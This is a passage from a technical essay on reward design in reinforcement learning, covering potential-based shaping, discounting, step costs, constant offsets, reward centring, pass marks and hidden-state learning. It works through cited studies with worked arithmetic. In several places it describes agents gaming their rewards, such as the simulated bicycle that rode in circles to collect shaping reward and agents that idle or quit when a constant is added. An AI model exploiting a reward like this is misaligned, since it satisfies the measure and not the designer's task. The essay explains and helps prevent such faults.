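Discounting can hide the fault in the simple bonus. With γ = 0.99, a two-step detour just before the goal earns about 1 point but reduces the value of the 100 points by about 2, so the agent does best by going straight to the goal. With γ = 0.999, the delay reduces that value by only 0.2 points, so the agent again does better by taking the detour. A designer could test the bonus at one setting, find it harmless, and then break the task by raising γ.

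### Why the added rewards cancel

Suppose an agent visits states with potentials Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ and Φ₃. The discounted sum of the added rewards is

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

The terms γΦ₁ and γ²Φ₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. For an episode of N steps, the same cancellation leaves γᴺΦ_N − Φ₀. The agent's actions can't affect Φ₀, because it is the potential of the starting state. If γᴺΦ_N is zero, shaping lowers the return of every policy by Φ₀. The best policy therefore stays the best, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the order of the other policies stays the same too.

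*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that in a task that never ends, the term γᴺΦ_N goes to zero as N grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a task with episodes, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that an agent can otherwise choose the wrong goal. In its example, one goal has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the agent starts from a state with zero potential, the first goal gives 1,000γ after shaping and the second gives 100 + 10γ. The agent will therefore choose the goal with no reward whenever γ is greater than 10/99, or about 0.1. With both final potentials set to zero, the goals give 0 and 100 again.

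Withholding the added reward on the last step isn't enough, because the agent would then keep the potential of the state just before the goal, and the potentials of such states can differ as much as those of the goals. Grześ also applies the rule to episodes that end at a time limit. The state the agent is in when time runs out gets a potential of zero in that episode but keeps its usual potential in others.

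The bonus in the bucket game, one point for every piece cleared, breaks this rule. An agent that clears three one-point pieces receives 6 points, while an agent that clears a single four-point piece receives 5, although the second agent has the higher true return. If the designer instead uses the number of cleared pieces as a potential and sets it to zero at the end, the rewards in the example episode become 0, 3, −1 and 2. They add up to the true return of 4, and the agent still gets its first bonus as soon as it clears a piece.

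Potential-based shaping gives the agent early feedback on its progress and later subtracts the extra reward, whereas the progress rewards that Chen and colleagues gave their vision-language model remained part of what it maximised.

The γ in the formula must also equal the learner's discount factor. If the designer gives a reward of Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to an agent that discounts by 0.99, the agent gains 3 − 2.97 = 0.03 points of discounted reward each time it moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 3 and back.

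Even with the correct formula, an agent can collect positive added rewards at every step of a loop, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. For example, if every state has a potential of −100 and γ is 0.99, each step adds a reward of −99 + 100 = 1. Over an endless episode, these rewards total 100 after discounting, whichever route the agent takes, so looping gains nothing. If the episode can end, the final state has a potential of zero, so the last step adds 100, which exactly replaces the added rewards the agent would have received by carrying on. Without that last reward, the agent would have a reason to prolong the episode.

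Ng and colleagues also prove that if the designer knows nothing about how the task works, no other added reward that depends only on the transition is guaranteed to preserve the best policy. The exceptions are changes such as multiplying all rewards by a positive number. Other bonuses may still be harmless in a particular task, as the simple corridor bonus is with γ = 0.99, but the designer has to know the task to be sure.

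### The bicycle that rode in circles

Researchers had met this problem before the theorem explained it. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that they first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

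A simplified version of their reward shows why the agent was rewarded for riding in circles. Suppose the agent earns a point for every metre it gets closer to a goal 1,000 metres away, and loses nothing for moving away. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points and ends the episode. If the agent rides in a circle with a 30-metre radius instead, it gets 60 metres closer during one half of each lap and 60 metres further away during the other, so each lap earns 60 points. After 17 laps, it has earned more than it would have by reaching the goal.

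A lap is about 188 metres long, so circling earns about 0.32 points per metre, compared with 1 point per metre on the straight route. The ratio is 1/π whatever the radius. But the agent can circle forever, so with little or no discounting it will eventually earn more than it would on the straight route. An extra reward of 1,000 points for arriving would only raise the number of laps this takes to 34. If the agent also lost a point for every metre it moved away from the goal, each lap would earn exactly zero. Without discounting, this corrected reward is potential-based, and the potential is minus the distance to the goal.

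The circling was a case of reward hacking, and more training would have made the agent better at it.

Bonuses for exploration can change the goal in a similar way, because an agent may keep looking for novelty instead of doing its task. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) converts such bonuses into a potential-based form. In two small test environments, one with a locked door and one with a cliff, the conversion kept the agent from settling on an inferior policy and sometimes sped up training.

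### Shaping as a different first guess

Shaping that leaves the ranking of policies unchanged can help only by changing how the agent gets to the best one. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, makes this precise for learners that keep a table of Q-values. A Q-value estimates the return the agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and acts well afterwards. Wiewiora proves that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as a learner without shaping whose initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s) in each state s.

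Take two learners in the corridor that each move their estimates halfway towards the latest evidence. The first starts with Q-values of 0 and receives the shaped reward. The second starts with Q-values equal to the potentials, 0, 3, 6 and 9, and receives the original reward. Both move right from the first state:

- The first learner receives −1 + 3 = 2 and expects 0 from the next state. Its evidence is 2, so its estimate rises from 0 to 1.
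- The second learner receives −1 and expects 3 from the next state. Its evidence is also 2, so its estimate also rises from 0 to 1.

When they move right again, the first learner's estimate for the second state rises from 0 to 1 and the second learner's rises from 3 to 4. The two learners' estimates always change by the same amount, so the gap between them stays equal to the state's potential for every action in that state. The usual rules for choosing actions depend only on differences between the Q-values of the available actions, so the two learners behave identically.

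Potential-based shaping therefore works like an initial estimate of how good each state is. Experience gradually corrects the estimate, and a learner that explores enough ends up with the same policy whatever the potential was. Until then, the potential influences what the learner tries first and how soon it finds the goal. Wiewiora warns that in tasks where the agent has to reach a goal quickly, initial values below the true ones can make the search take exponentially long in the number of states and actions. With initial values above the true ones, the time is polynomial if the outcomes of actions are certain. The proof that shaping is equivalent to setting initial values covers Q-learning and related algorithms that store their values in tables. In a neural network, an update for one state changes the estimates for others, so the equivalence need not hold exactly.

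The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. In the corridor, these values are 97, 98, 99 and 100. With these potentials, every move to the right earns a reward of −1 + 1 = 0, every move to the left earns −1 − 1 = −2, and entering the goal earns 100 − 100 = 0. The agent only has to choose the action with the highest immediate reward. Someone who already knew all these values would not need to train an agent. However, Allchin could calculate them for his small test tasks and used them to help agents learn the hidden state, as a later section describes.

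Designers usually have to estimate the potential. Ng and colleagues did this in a grid where each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. They divided the number of moves to the goal by 0.8 and made the result negative, so a state ten moves away got a potential of −12.5. In a second grid, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. They based the potential on the share of the five subgoals remaining, so the agent could earn shaping reward for collecting a flag even when the next flag lay in the opposite direction from the goal.

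Two potentials that rank states in the same way can still have different effects on learning. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent moves from a state with a potential of 900 to one with 903. The added reward is 0.99 × 903 − 900 = −6.03, so the agent loses points for making progress. It would lose even more for moving back, but if its initial Q-values are 0, every untried action looks better than the one that brought it closer, so it will try them all instead of following the potential. Subtracting 900 from every potential changes the added reward to 2.97. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives such a shift from the initial Q-values and the task's own rewards, and tests it on grids and two standard control problems. The paper also shows that a continuous potential can't always reward progress and punish retreat. One likely reason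 is that a short step may raise the potential by less than discounting takes away.

Some later methods let the potential depend on the action as well as the state. This lets designers give more specific hints but loses some of the protection, because the gap between shaped and unshaped Q-values is no longer the same for every action. If two actions are worth 5 and 4 and have potentials of 3 and 0, their shaped values are 2 and 4, and the agent will choose the wrong one unless it corrects for the potentials first. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), a 2015 method was presented as a way to convert any added reward into this form, but a 2022 analysis found that the conversion could change the best policy. The 2022 analysis proposed reducing the added reward to zero by the end of training.

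### Harmless in theory, harmful in practice

An added reward can also prevent the agent from finding the best policy, even when it doesn't change which policy is best. Malegaonkar and colleagues tested this in a game where the agent has to find an invisible path across a grid. A step off the path sends the agent back to the start, so it has to remember where it went wrong. In every version, the agent gets one point for completing the path. The table shows how often two of the networks they tested succeeded with different added rewards, averaged over ten training runs.

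| Added reward | GRU | RetNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 16% |
| 0.1 for each step of new progress along the path | 31% | 75% |
| A tiny reward for re-entering known cells | 3% | 7% |
| A small penalty for stepping off the path | 0% | 0% |

The reward for re-entering known cells adds up to at most 0.1 per episode, so an agent does far better by completing the path. But this reward is easy to get, and it made both networks less successful than they were with no added reward. The penalty of 1/128 of a point per step off the path doesn't affect an agent that knows the path, but an agent that is still searching is penalized for every wrong guess and almost never gets the point for finishing, so it learns to stop searching. With the penalty, the success rate of all six networks in the study fell to zero. With an added bonus for visiting unfamiliar places, RetNet recovered to 55% or 57%, depending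 on the type of bonus.

A designer therefore has to check both whether an added reward preserves the best policy and how it affects an agent that doesn't yet know the task. How often the reward arrives is a poor guide to that effect. The experimenters made the reward for known cells arrive as often as the reward for progress, but only the reward for progress gave the agent information it needed to remember.

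### How much exploration a hint can save

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, calculate how much a good hint can speed up learning. The hint consists of a rough estimate of each state's value and a factor β, where the true value is never more than β times the estimate. Their algorithm gives the agent a bonus for trying actions it has rarely taken. It uses the hint to scale this bonus and to cap its estimates of how good each state could be, rather than adding the hint to the reward.

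Suppose the best policy is worth 10 points from a junction, and the hint implies that turning left can't earn more than 6. The algorithm is optimistic, so with high probability its estimate for the best action never falls below 10. After a few visits, its estimate for turning left falls to about 6, and the agent stops going that way, so it also stops visiting the states it can reach only by turning left.

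The main term in their regret bound therefore grows with the square root of the number of states that the hint can't rule out, rather than the total number of states. If the agent starts in the middle of a maze and the hint rules out half of it, this term falls by about 29%. If the hint rules out 99% of the states, the term falls by 90%. The bound also includes the regret from learning which actions are bad, but this part grows only with the logarithm of the number of episodes.

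In simulated mazes, the hints helped a great deal in a corridor that ran in both directions from the start, with the goal on one side, but much less in a corridor with only one direction to explore. Estimates within a factor of 1.2 or 1.5 of the truth worked about equally well. Much less accurate estimates slowed learning, especially in corridors, where a bad estimate could affect one of the few routes to the goal. The experimenters made the hints by distorting the true values, which someone designing a real task would not have. Gupta and colleagues note that practitioners rarely use pure potential-based shaping and usually handcraft rewards that may change the goal.

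### Guiding a robot arm or charging it for time

Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared a hand-crafted reward with a much simpler, minimum-time reward in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a simulated two-joint arm to move its fingertip to a target. With the hand-crafted reward, the agent lost points at each step in proportion to the fingertip's distance from the target and gained a point for each step the fingertip was inside it. Each of these episodes lasted 1,000 steps. With the minimum-time reward, the agent lost one point per step until the fingertip came almost to a stop on the target, which ended the episode. The next section covers per-step penalties in general.

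The guided agents learned faster and more steadily. But after training, the minimum-time agents reached large targets about three times as fast and small targets about twice as fast, across 30 training runs per reward. They also stayed on the target longer.

With the small target, the minimum-time agents also collected more of the guiding reward than the agents trained on it, so the guided agents had failed to maximise their own reward. The guiding reward may have changed the goal, since it rewards closeness at every step and is not potential-based, but that can't be the whole explanation. Differences in how episodes ended may also have contributed. A guided agent that arrives after 50 steps spends the other 950 on the target, while a minimum-time agent starts a new attempt and gets more practice at reaching. Only the minimum-time agents had to come nearly to a stop, which could explain why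 they stayed on the target longer. The experiment doesn't separate these effects from the effect of the reward.

The advantage was smaller on physical robots. Vasan and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on two industrial arms that had to find their targets, and the minimum-time policies were only slightly faster. They also trained two wheeled robots with the minimum-time reward alone. Each of the four robots learned from camera images, with one to four and a half hours of experience.

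The minimum-time reward works only if the untrained agent reaches the goal by chance often enough. Vasan and colleagues adjusted the time limit, aiming for an average of at least 10 arrivals in 20,000 steps of random movement. One of the arms reached its target about 13 times with limits of 3 or 6 seconds but only about 8 times with a limit of 30 seconds, because a long limit leaves the arm stuck in unhelpful positions for longer. If no time limit produces enough arrivals, the designer needs another method, such as shaping or a series of easier tasks.

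Researchers have also begun to automate reward design. Vasan and colleagues describe systems in which a language model writes the reward function and an evolutionary search improves it, and others that use a vision-language model as the reward function. They object that these methods need a lot of computation and that vision-language models often give feedback too imprecise for tasks with fine spatial detail. They also cite evidence that people who design rewards by trial and error tend to fit them to one learning algorithm. An automated search could well do the same. But Ng and colleagues' theorem holds for any potential, including one that a model produces. If a designer uses a model's progress score as the potential and sets it to zero at the end of each episode, mistakes in the score can slow training but can't make riding in circles worth more than reaching the goal.

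## Step costs, constant offsets and pass marks

Vasan and colleagues gave their robots a reward of −1 for each step until they reached the goal. They could instead have given +1 on arrival and 0 before it. Either reward can make the shortest route the best policy, but the choice between them can change how quickly an agent learns and what it ends up doing. Adding a constant to every reward, or moving a pass mark up or down, can also change both, even though these adjustments can look harmless.

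### One point at the goal or minus one per step

*Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997) compares a goal reward with a step cost. With the goal reward, the agent gets 1 for the action that reaches the goal and 0 for every other action. The best return from a state d steps away is γ^(d−1), where γ is the discount factor, so the agent prefers short routes only if γ is below 1. With the step cost, every action earns −1, and the best return without discounting is −d.

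Before the agent first reaches the goal, every step earns the same reward, which is 0 in one scheme and −1 in the other. Neither reward carries any information about where the goal is, but a simple learner searches very differently under the two.

Koenig's learner keeps a table of Q-values that all start at 0. It always takes the action with the highest Q-value, and then replaces that Q-value with

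r + γ × (the highest Q-value in the new state)

where r is the reward it has just received. With a goal reward, this sum is 0 until the first success, so the table never changes and the agent has no record of what it has tried. If it broke ties in a fixed order, it could go round in a loop forever. Koenig therefore assumes that it breaks ties at random, which means that it wanders at random until it happens to reach the goal. With a step cost, the first action it tries in a state drops to −1 or lower. The next time the agent is in that state, it prefers an action it hasn't tried.

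Suppose ten rooms stand in a row, each with one door to the next room and one door back to the first. The goal lies beyond the tenth room. An agent that picks doors at random has to pick the right one ten times in a row, which takes 2,046 steps on average. With a step cost and no discounting, Koenig's learner needs at most 175 steps, however it breaks ties. With twenty rooms, the random agent takes about 2.1 million steps on average, and Koenig's learner needs at most 650.

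Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, prove general bounds of this kind. Earlier work had concluded that an uninformed learner needs exponential time for such tasks unless designers add something to the algorithm, such as a count of how often it has tried each action. Koenig and Simmons show that changing the reward is enough. In Koenig's account of the results, for a task with n states:

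- With a goal reward, discounting and initial values of 0, the average number of steps to the first success can grow at least exponentially with n.
- With a step cost, no discounting and initial values of 0, the number of steps is at most of order n³. Koenig extends the analysis to discounting by showing that the discounted learner chooses the same actions.

The step-cost bound assumes that an action taken in a given state always has the same outcome and that each update completely replaces the old value. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons also assume that the agent always recognises its state, that it can reach every state from every other, and that no two actions in a state have the same outcome.

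The exponential figure describes the worst tasks, such as the rooms, where one wrong door undoes the progress made through many right ones. Koenig shows that even moving at random takes only polynomial time on an open grid, where the agent can undo any move with another.

No algorithm that starts without knowledge of the actions' effects can improve on the n³ bound by more than a constant factor in every task. Koenig and Simmons describe a task in which any such algorithm may need n³/6 − n/6 steps. In other tasks, a learner that maps the states it has visited can do far better than Q-learning, because it can plan a short route to actions it hasn't tried. The step cost only helps the agent avoid what it has already tried. In one example with 101 states, Q-learning can need at least 62,475 steps, while a learner with a map needs at most 3,974.

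### Why the starting values matter

A step cost works because it makes the initial values of 0 too high. A designer can get the same effect by keeping the goal reward and raising the initial values. Wiewiora proved that shaping is equivalent to setting initial values, so the two methods can be matched exactly. With a discount factor of 0.9, a Q-learner that gets −1 per step and starts with values of 0 makes the same choices as one that gets 9 at the goal and 0 on every other step, and starts with values of 10. After an ordinary first move, the first learner's Q-value falls from 0 to −1 and the second's falls from 10 to 9.

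*Reward function and initial values*, by Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, gives a rule for predicting an agent's early behaviour. If every ordinary step earns r, an agent that never reaches the goal collects a discounted total of r/(1 − γ). Initial values above this threshold make untried actions look better than tried ones, so the agent explores systematically. If the initial values equal the threshold, the agent wanders randomly. Lower values make familiar states look best, and the agent moves in circles. With γ = 0.9, the threshold is 0 for the goal reward and −10 for the step cost, so an initial value of 0 is neutral under the first and optimistic under the second.

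Matignon and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated mouse in a maze of 20 by 20 cells, with a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. The mouse moved in the intended direction only 60% of the time. With initial values above 0, it found the cheese sooner in the first trials, but it kept exploring after it knew the way, so later trials took longer than with initial values of 0. With values below 0, it took so long to find the cheese that the researchers left the results out.

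A step cost may give a neural network much less direction, because trying one action can also lower the network's estimates for untried ones. This may be one reason why Vasan and colleagues still needed their untrained robots to reach the goal by chance fairly often, even though the robots lost a point for each step. A step cost at least gives the agent no reason to stand still. By contrast, when Malegaonkar and colleagues penalized agents for leaving the path, the agents learned to stop searching.

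A goal reward and a step cost can also have different best policies if the agent can fail permanently. Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, study robots that may fall down a staircase, where arriving matters more than arriving quickly. Suppose a robot can reach its goal in four steps past a staircase, with a 10% risk of a fall that ends the episode, or in ten steps by a safe route. With an undiscounted goal reward, the risky route is worth 0.9 and the safe one 1, so the robot takes the safe one. With a step cost, they are worth about −4 and −10, so it takes the risky one. If the stairs are closer than the goal, the best policy under the step cost is to fall down them deliberately. With a goal reward discounted at γ = 0.95, the risky route is worth 0.77 and the safe one 0.63, so the robot still takes the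 risky one.

### Adding a constant to every reward

The robot on the stairs illustrates a general problem. Adding a constant c to every reward adds c × T to the return of an episode with T steps. If the agent can influence how long the episode lasts, a positive c rewards it for prolonging the episode and a negative c rewards it for ending the episode sooner.

Suppose an agent can finish a task in 3 steps for 10 points, or idle for 20 steps and earn nothing.

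| Constant added to each reward | Finish in 3 steps | Idle for 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| +0.5 | 11.5 | 10 |
| +1 | 13 | 20 |
| −1 | 7 | −20 |

The best policy changes when c passes 10/17, or about 0.59. With an extra point per step, the agent should idle.

A negative constant causes the opposite fault. If finishing a task takes 12 steps and earns 10, while quitting after one step earns 0, then subtracting 1 per step changes the totals to −2 for finishing and −1 for quitting, so the agent should quit. A designer who wants a step cost to discourage delay has to make sure that the agent can end the task early only by succeeding, or that the reward for success outweighs the penalty for the extra steps.

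Discounting can again hide the fault. With γ = 0.9 and an extra point per step, finishing in the first example is worth 10.8 and idling 8.8, so the agent still finishes. With γ = 0.99, the values are 12.8 and 18.2, so it idles. According to Matignon and colleagues, if the agent can idle forever and each ordinary step gives a reward of r, the reward for reaching the goal must exceed r/(1 − γ), or the best policy is to stay away from the goal. If r is 1, the goal reward must be more than 10 with γ = 0.9 and more than 100 with γ = 0.99.

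The constant leaves the best policy unchanged if every episode has the same length whatever the agent does. A designer can ensure this by continuing to give the constant after the agent finishes, until the episode reaches a fixed length. In the example, finishing would then earn 10 + 20 = 30 points and idling would earn 20. The constant also leaves the best policy unchanged in a task that never ends, because it adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every state under every policy. In a discounted episodic task, the designer can keep the best policy unchanged by adding the kind of final reward that potential-based shaping requires.

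### Reward centring

Even where a constant can't change the best policy, it can slow learning. For example, adding one point per step with γ = 0.9 raises the threshold for initial values from 0 to 10, so initial values of 0 become too low and the agent tends to repeat whatever it tried first. People can also respond differently to the same differences in payoff when the payoffs appear as gains rather than losses, as a later section describes.

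A second reason is that small differences between states are hard to learn when all the values are large. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a loop of three states, A, B and C, in which moving from A to B earns 3 and the other moves earn nothing. The average reward is 1 per step. With γ = 0.8, the values of A, B and C are 6.15, 3.93 and 4.92. With γ = 0.99, they are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. A learner that starts from 0 then has to raise all three estimates to about 100, and a 2% error in one of them is as large as the difference between the best and worst states. Adding 10 to every reward would raise each value by another 1,000.

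Reward centring removes this shared amount by subtracting the average reward from every reward. In the loop with γ = 0.99, the values become 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. A constant added to every reward raises the average by the same amount, so it cancels out. The learner can estimate the average by moving a running estimate slightly towards each new reward.

Naik and colleagues tested this on a row of seven states in which the agent moved left or right at random. Leaving the right end earned 7 and leaving the left end earned 1, so the average reward was 0.25 per step. Centring reduced the errors in the estimated values much faster, especially with γ = 0.99. The final error was slightly higher than without centring because the estimate of the average reward kept changing.

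A running average of rewards is less reliable when the agent follows one policy while learning about another, because it measures the rewards of the policy the agent follows. When the agent moved right 70% of the time but was learning about random movement, the estimate settled at about 0.5 instead of 0.25. With γ = 0.99, that error shifts every value by 25 points. A second version of the method therefore adjusts the average using the same prediction error that updates the values, with a correction for the difference between the two policies.

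They also report that in control problems, where the agent chooses its actions, shifting the rewards by a constant made standard methods perform much worse but did not affect centred ones. A follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025), applied centring to deep learning algorithms. On simulated robots, centring raised the reward per step by an average of 9% to 158%, depending on the algorithm.

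These results concern tasks that never end. In a task with episodes of varying length, subtracting the average reward is a constant offset and can change the best policy in the ways described above.

### How strict should a pass mark be?

A pass mark determines which episodes earn any reward, but doesn't change how long an episode lasts. In *The RL Perceptron*, Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023) built a model simple enough that they could calculate the effect exactly.

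In each episode, a learner called the student makes T decisions between two actions. For each decision, it sees a long list of random numbers x, multiplies each by a weight, and chooses an action based on whether the sum is positive or negative. A second set of weights, called the teacher, determines the correct action in the same way. The student never sees the teacher's answers, but it gets a reward at the end of the episode if at least n of its T decisions were correct. Its decisions don't affect which numbers it sees next.

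After a rewarded episode, the student changes its weights w by

(η / (T√D)) × Σₜ yₜxₜ

where D is the number of weights, yₜ is its action at step t (+1 or −1), and η combines the size of the reward with the learning rate. This makes the student more likely to repeat every action it took, including the wrong ones. After a failed episode, it changes nothing. The rule is a simplified version of REINFORCE, and simulations with the exact algorithm gave similar results.

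The student may have hundreds of weights, but when D is large, two numbers are enough to follow its progress. One, R, measures how far its weights agree with the teacher's, and the other, Q, measures how large its weights are. The overlap ρ = R/√Q is 0 for a student that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The probability of a correct decision is

P = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π

If the student has to get every decision right, the agreement R grows at the rate

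dR/dα = (η/√(2π)) × (1 + ρ) × P^(T−1)

where α is the number of episodes divided by D. A similar equation describes Q. The last factor, P^(T−1), is the chance that all the other decisions in the episode are correct as well. With T = 13, it is 1/4,096 for a student that guesses and about 0.28 for one that is right 90% of the time. Learning therefore stays almost flat for a long time and then accelerates sharply. Longer episodes make the flat period longer.

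Lowering the pass mark shortens the wait but makes each pass less informative. For 13 decisions, the binomial distribution gives these figures:

| Correct decisions needed | Chance that a guessing student passes | Share of its decisions that are correct when it passes | Chance that a student with 95% accuracy passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.01% | 100% | 51% |
| 10 | 4.6% | 79% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 50% | 61% | Almost 100% |

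With a pass mark of 7, the guessing student gets a reward in about half of its episodes and starts to improve immediately. But once it is right 95% of the time, it passes almost every episode, and the reward strengthens its remaining mistakes along with everything else it does. With a pass mark of 13, it still loses the reward if it makes a single mistake.

Patel and colleagues found this trade-off in both their equations and their simulations. With lower pass marks, students learned faster at first but ended up further from the teacher. Lowering the mark changes which decisions the learning rule strengthens during training. The best policy stays the same, because a perfect student has the highest chance of passing at any mark.

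Punishing failure also shortens the flat period, because the student learns from the many episodes it fails as well. Small penalties helped, but larger ones could create a second stopping point at low accuracy. For a range of penalties, a student starting with random weights would very probably get stuck there. This range was wider for episodes of 13 decisions than for episodes of 8. For penalties just below the range, learning became extremely slow.

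### Lives in Bossfight and survival times in Pong

Patel and colleagues also looked for the trade-off in two video games. In a modified version of Bossfight, the agent moved left or right to dodge projectiles and got a reward only if it survived for 100 steps. The experimenters varied the pass mark by giving the agent one life or four. With four lives, it could take three hits and still earn the reward.

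Across ten runs of each, the agents trained with one life learned more slowly than those trained with four but eventually did better. Their networks also gave more weight to nearby projectiles. The experimenters tested both groups with one life, so the four-life agents faced a stricter rule in the test than in training. They may have been doing nearly as well as they could under the four-life rule, where avoiding every hit brought little extra reward. The result is still relevant to a designer who lowers the pass mark to speed up training but wants the agent to avoid every mistake afterwards.

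In Pong, every agent failed as soon as it missed the ball, and the experimenters varied how long it had to keep the ball in play to earn a reward, from 30 to 90 steps. A deep network chose the moves, and random starting positions and random repetition of actions kept it from memorising a sequence. Agents with longer targets learned more slowly at first. Later, those with a target of 70 steps improved faster than those with 50, which improved faster than those with 30. But the agents with a target of 90 steps were still earning too few rewards to overtake the others when training ended, and performance hadn't levelled off. The Pong results therefore support the claim about speed better than the claim about final accuracy.

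A designer can change the standard during training. For students that must get every decision right, Patel and colleagues calculated the episode length that gives the fastest improvement at each moment. The best schedule starts with short episodes and lengthens them as the student improves, and students trained on it learned faster than students trained with a fixed length. They did not calculate a schedule for n, but raising the pass mark during training should help for a similar reason, since it keeps passes from being very rare at the start or almost automatic at the end.

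## Whether reward teaches an agent the hidden state of its task

The student in Patel and colleagues' model could see everything it needed for each decision. In many tasks, though, the right action depends on a state that the agent can't see and has to work out from earlier events, such as which bucket is open in the bucket game. Even when an agent would earn more by tracking that state, training on reward often fails to teach it to do so, including in a task with only two hidden states.

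### Steering a hidden automaton

Allchin builds test tasks from finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed set of states, some of which count as accepting, and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the input symbol. The parity task described in the first section is an automaton with two states, even and odd. A 1 switches the state, a 0 leaves it unchanged, and the even state is accepting.

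At each step, the agent chooses the next symbol with probability 0.5, called the control probability. Otherwise, the environment picks one at random. The agent sees every symbol, whether it controls the current step, and how many steps remain. It never sees the automaton's state, although it could always calculate the state from the symbols. Its only reward is 1 at the end of the episode if the automaton is in an accepting state.

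Allchin works backwards from the last step to find the success rate of the best possible policy. Dividing the agent's success rate by this figure gives its oracle-normalised reward, which is 1 for perfect play. In parity, a perfect player only needs to get the last symbol right. If the agent chooses that symbol, it can always make the count even, but if the environment chooses it, the count ends even half the time. The best success rate is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Random play succeeds half the time, so its normalised reward is 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67.

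The second measurement comes from the state probe, here a linear classifier. Its gap is its accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. If the most common state occurs 40% of the time and the probe is right 70% of the time, the gap is +0.30. The probe's recovery is its gap divided by the largest possible gap, which here is 0.60, so its recovery is 0.5.

A small gap could also mean that the network cannot store the state. To rule this out, Allchin trained a GRU, a common type of recurrent network, directly on the correct states. It predicted them perfectly, even on strings four times as long as the training strings. So when a GRU trained on reward doesn't encode the state, the cause is how it learned.

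### Why an agent that ignores the count gets no useful signal

If an untrained agent puts a 1 in the middle of a parity string and the environment picks at least one later symbol, the final number of 1s is equally likely to be even or odd, whatever the agent did earlier, because the environment's symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. As long as the agent doesn't adjust its later choices to the symbols it sees, its early action affects the outcome only if it also controls every later step. With ten steps to go, the chance that it controls all of them is 1 in 1,024.

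The last symbol decides the outcome, but the right choice depends on the count. A 1 succeeds after an odd count and fails after an even one. If the agent's choice doesn't depend on the count, both cases are about equally common, so 1 and 0 each earn the reward about half the time, and the learning rule strengthens both choices equally often. The reward favours a particular choice only once the network's activity already differs between odd and even counts, and training was supposed to produce that difference.

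Allchin proves a general bound for the first part of this argument. For an action followed by s more steps, the expected learning signal is at most proportional to

(c + (1 − c)σ)^s

where c is the control probability and σ measures how much of the difference between states survives one random symbol. In parity, σ is 0, so the signal shrinks as 0.5^s. The bound assumes that the agent's later choices ignore both its action and the later symbols. An agent can escape it by remembering one random symbol and repeating it later, since two identical symbols leave the count's parity unchanged. Learning from the last few steps can also change weights that the network uses throughout the episode. Allchin therefore presents the bound as a possible reason for slow learning, and not as a proof that learning is impossible.

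The argument doesn't apply to tasks with a single final reward in which the agent can reach an accepting state that it never leaves. Later random symbols can't undo the agent's success in these tasks, so an early action keeps its full effect on the reward.

### Training algorithms, longer training and a better reward

With such a weak signal, the choice of training algorithm matters a lot. Allchin compared two algorithms, A2C and PPO, in an experiment with hypotheses and a decision rule fixed in advance. A2C is REINFORCE with a learned estimate of the expected return, which reduces noise. PPO makes several small updates from each batch of episodes and limits how far each one can change the policy. Each algorithm either gave every step credit for the full final reward (broadcast credit) or gave earlier steps less credit (discounted credit). With a discount factor of 0.99, an action 30 steps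 before the end gets credit for 74% of the reward.

In the second task, the symbols form a binary number, and the agent succeeds if the number is divisible by 3. For example, 110 is six, so it counts as a success. Random play earns a normalised reward of 0.48. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Algorithm and credit | Parity: reward | Parity: probe gap | Divisible by 3: reward | Divisible by 3: probe gap |
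|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, broadcast | 0.66 | +0.01 | 0.51 | +0.02 |
| A2C, discounted | 0.65 | +0.02 | 0.66 | +0.15 |
| PPO, broadcast | 0.79 | +0.13 | 0.96 | +0.34 |
| PPO, discounted | 0.80 | +0.20 | 0.80 | +0.21 |

In parity, A2C did no better than random play, and its networks contained almost no information about the count. Changing the credit scheme made no difference, but switching to PPO raised both reward and probe gap. But PPO's score of 0.80 means it succeeded only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 75% for perfect play, and its results varied widely between runs. The same GRU can reach a gap of about +0.46 in parity when it learns from the correct states.

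Allchin then gave A2C with broadcast credit five times as much training. In the divisibility task, the reward rose from 0.51 to 0.95 and the probe gap from +0.02 to +0.34, so the earlier failure was due to a lack of training. In parity, the reward stayed at 0.67 and the gap at +0.02 across ten runs. When an agent is stuck at the level of random play, a designer can't tell from its reward whether more training would help.

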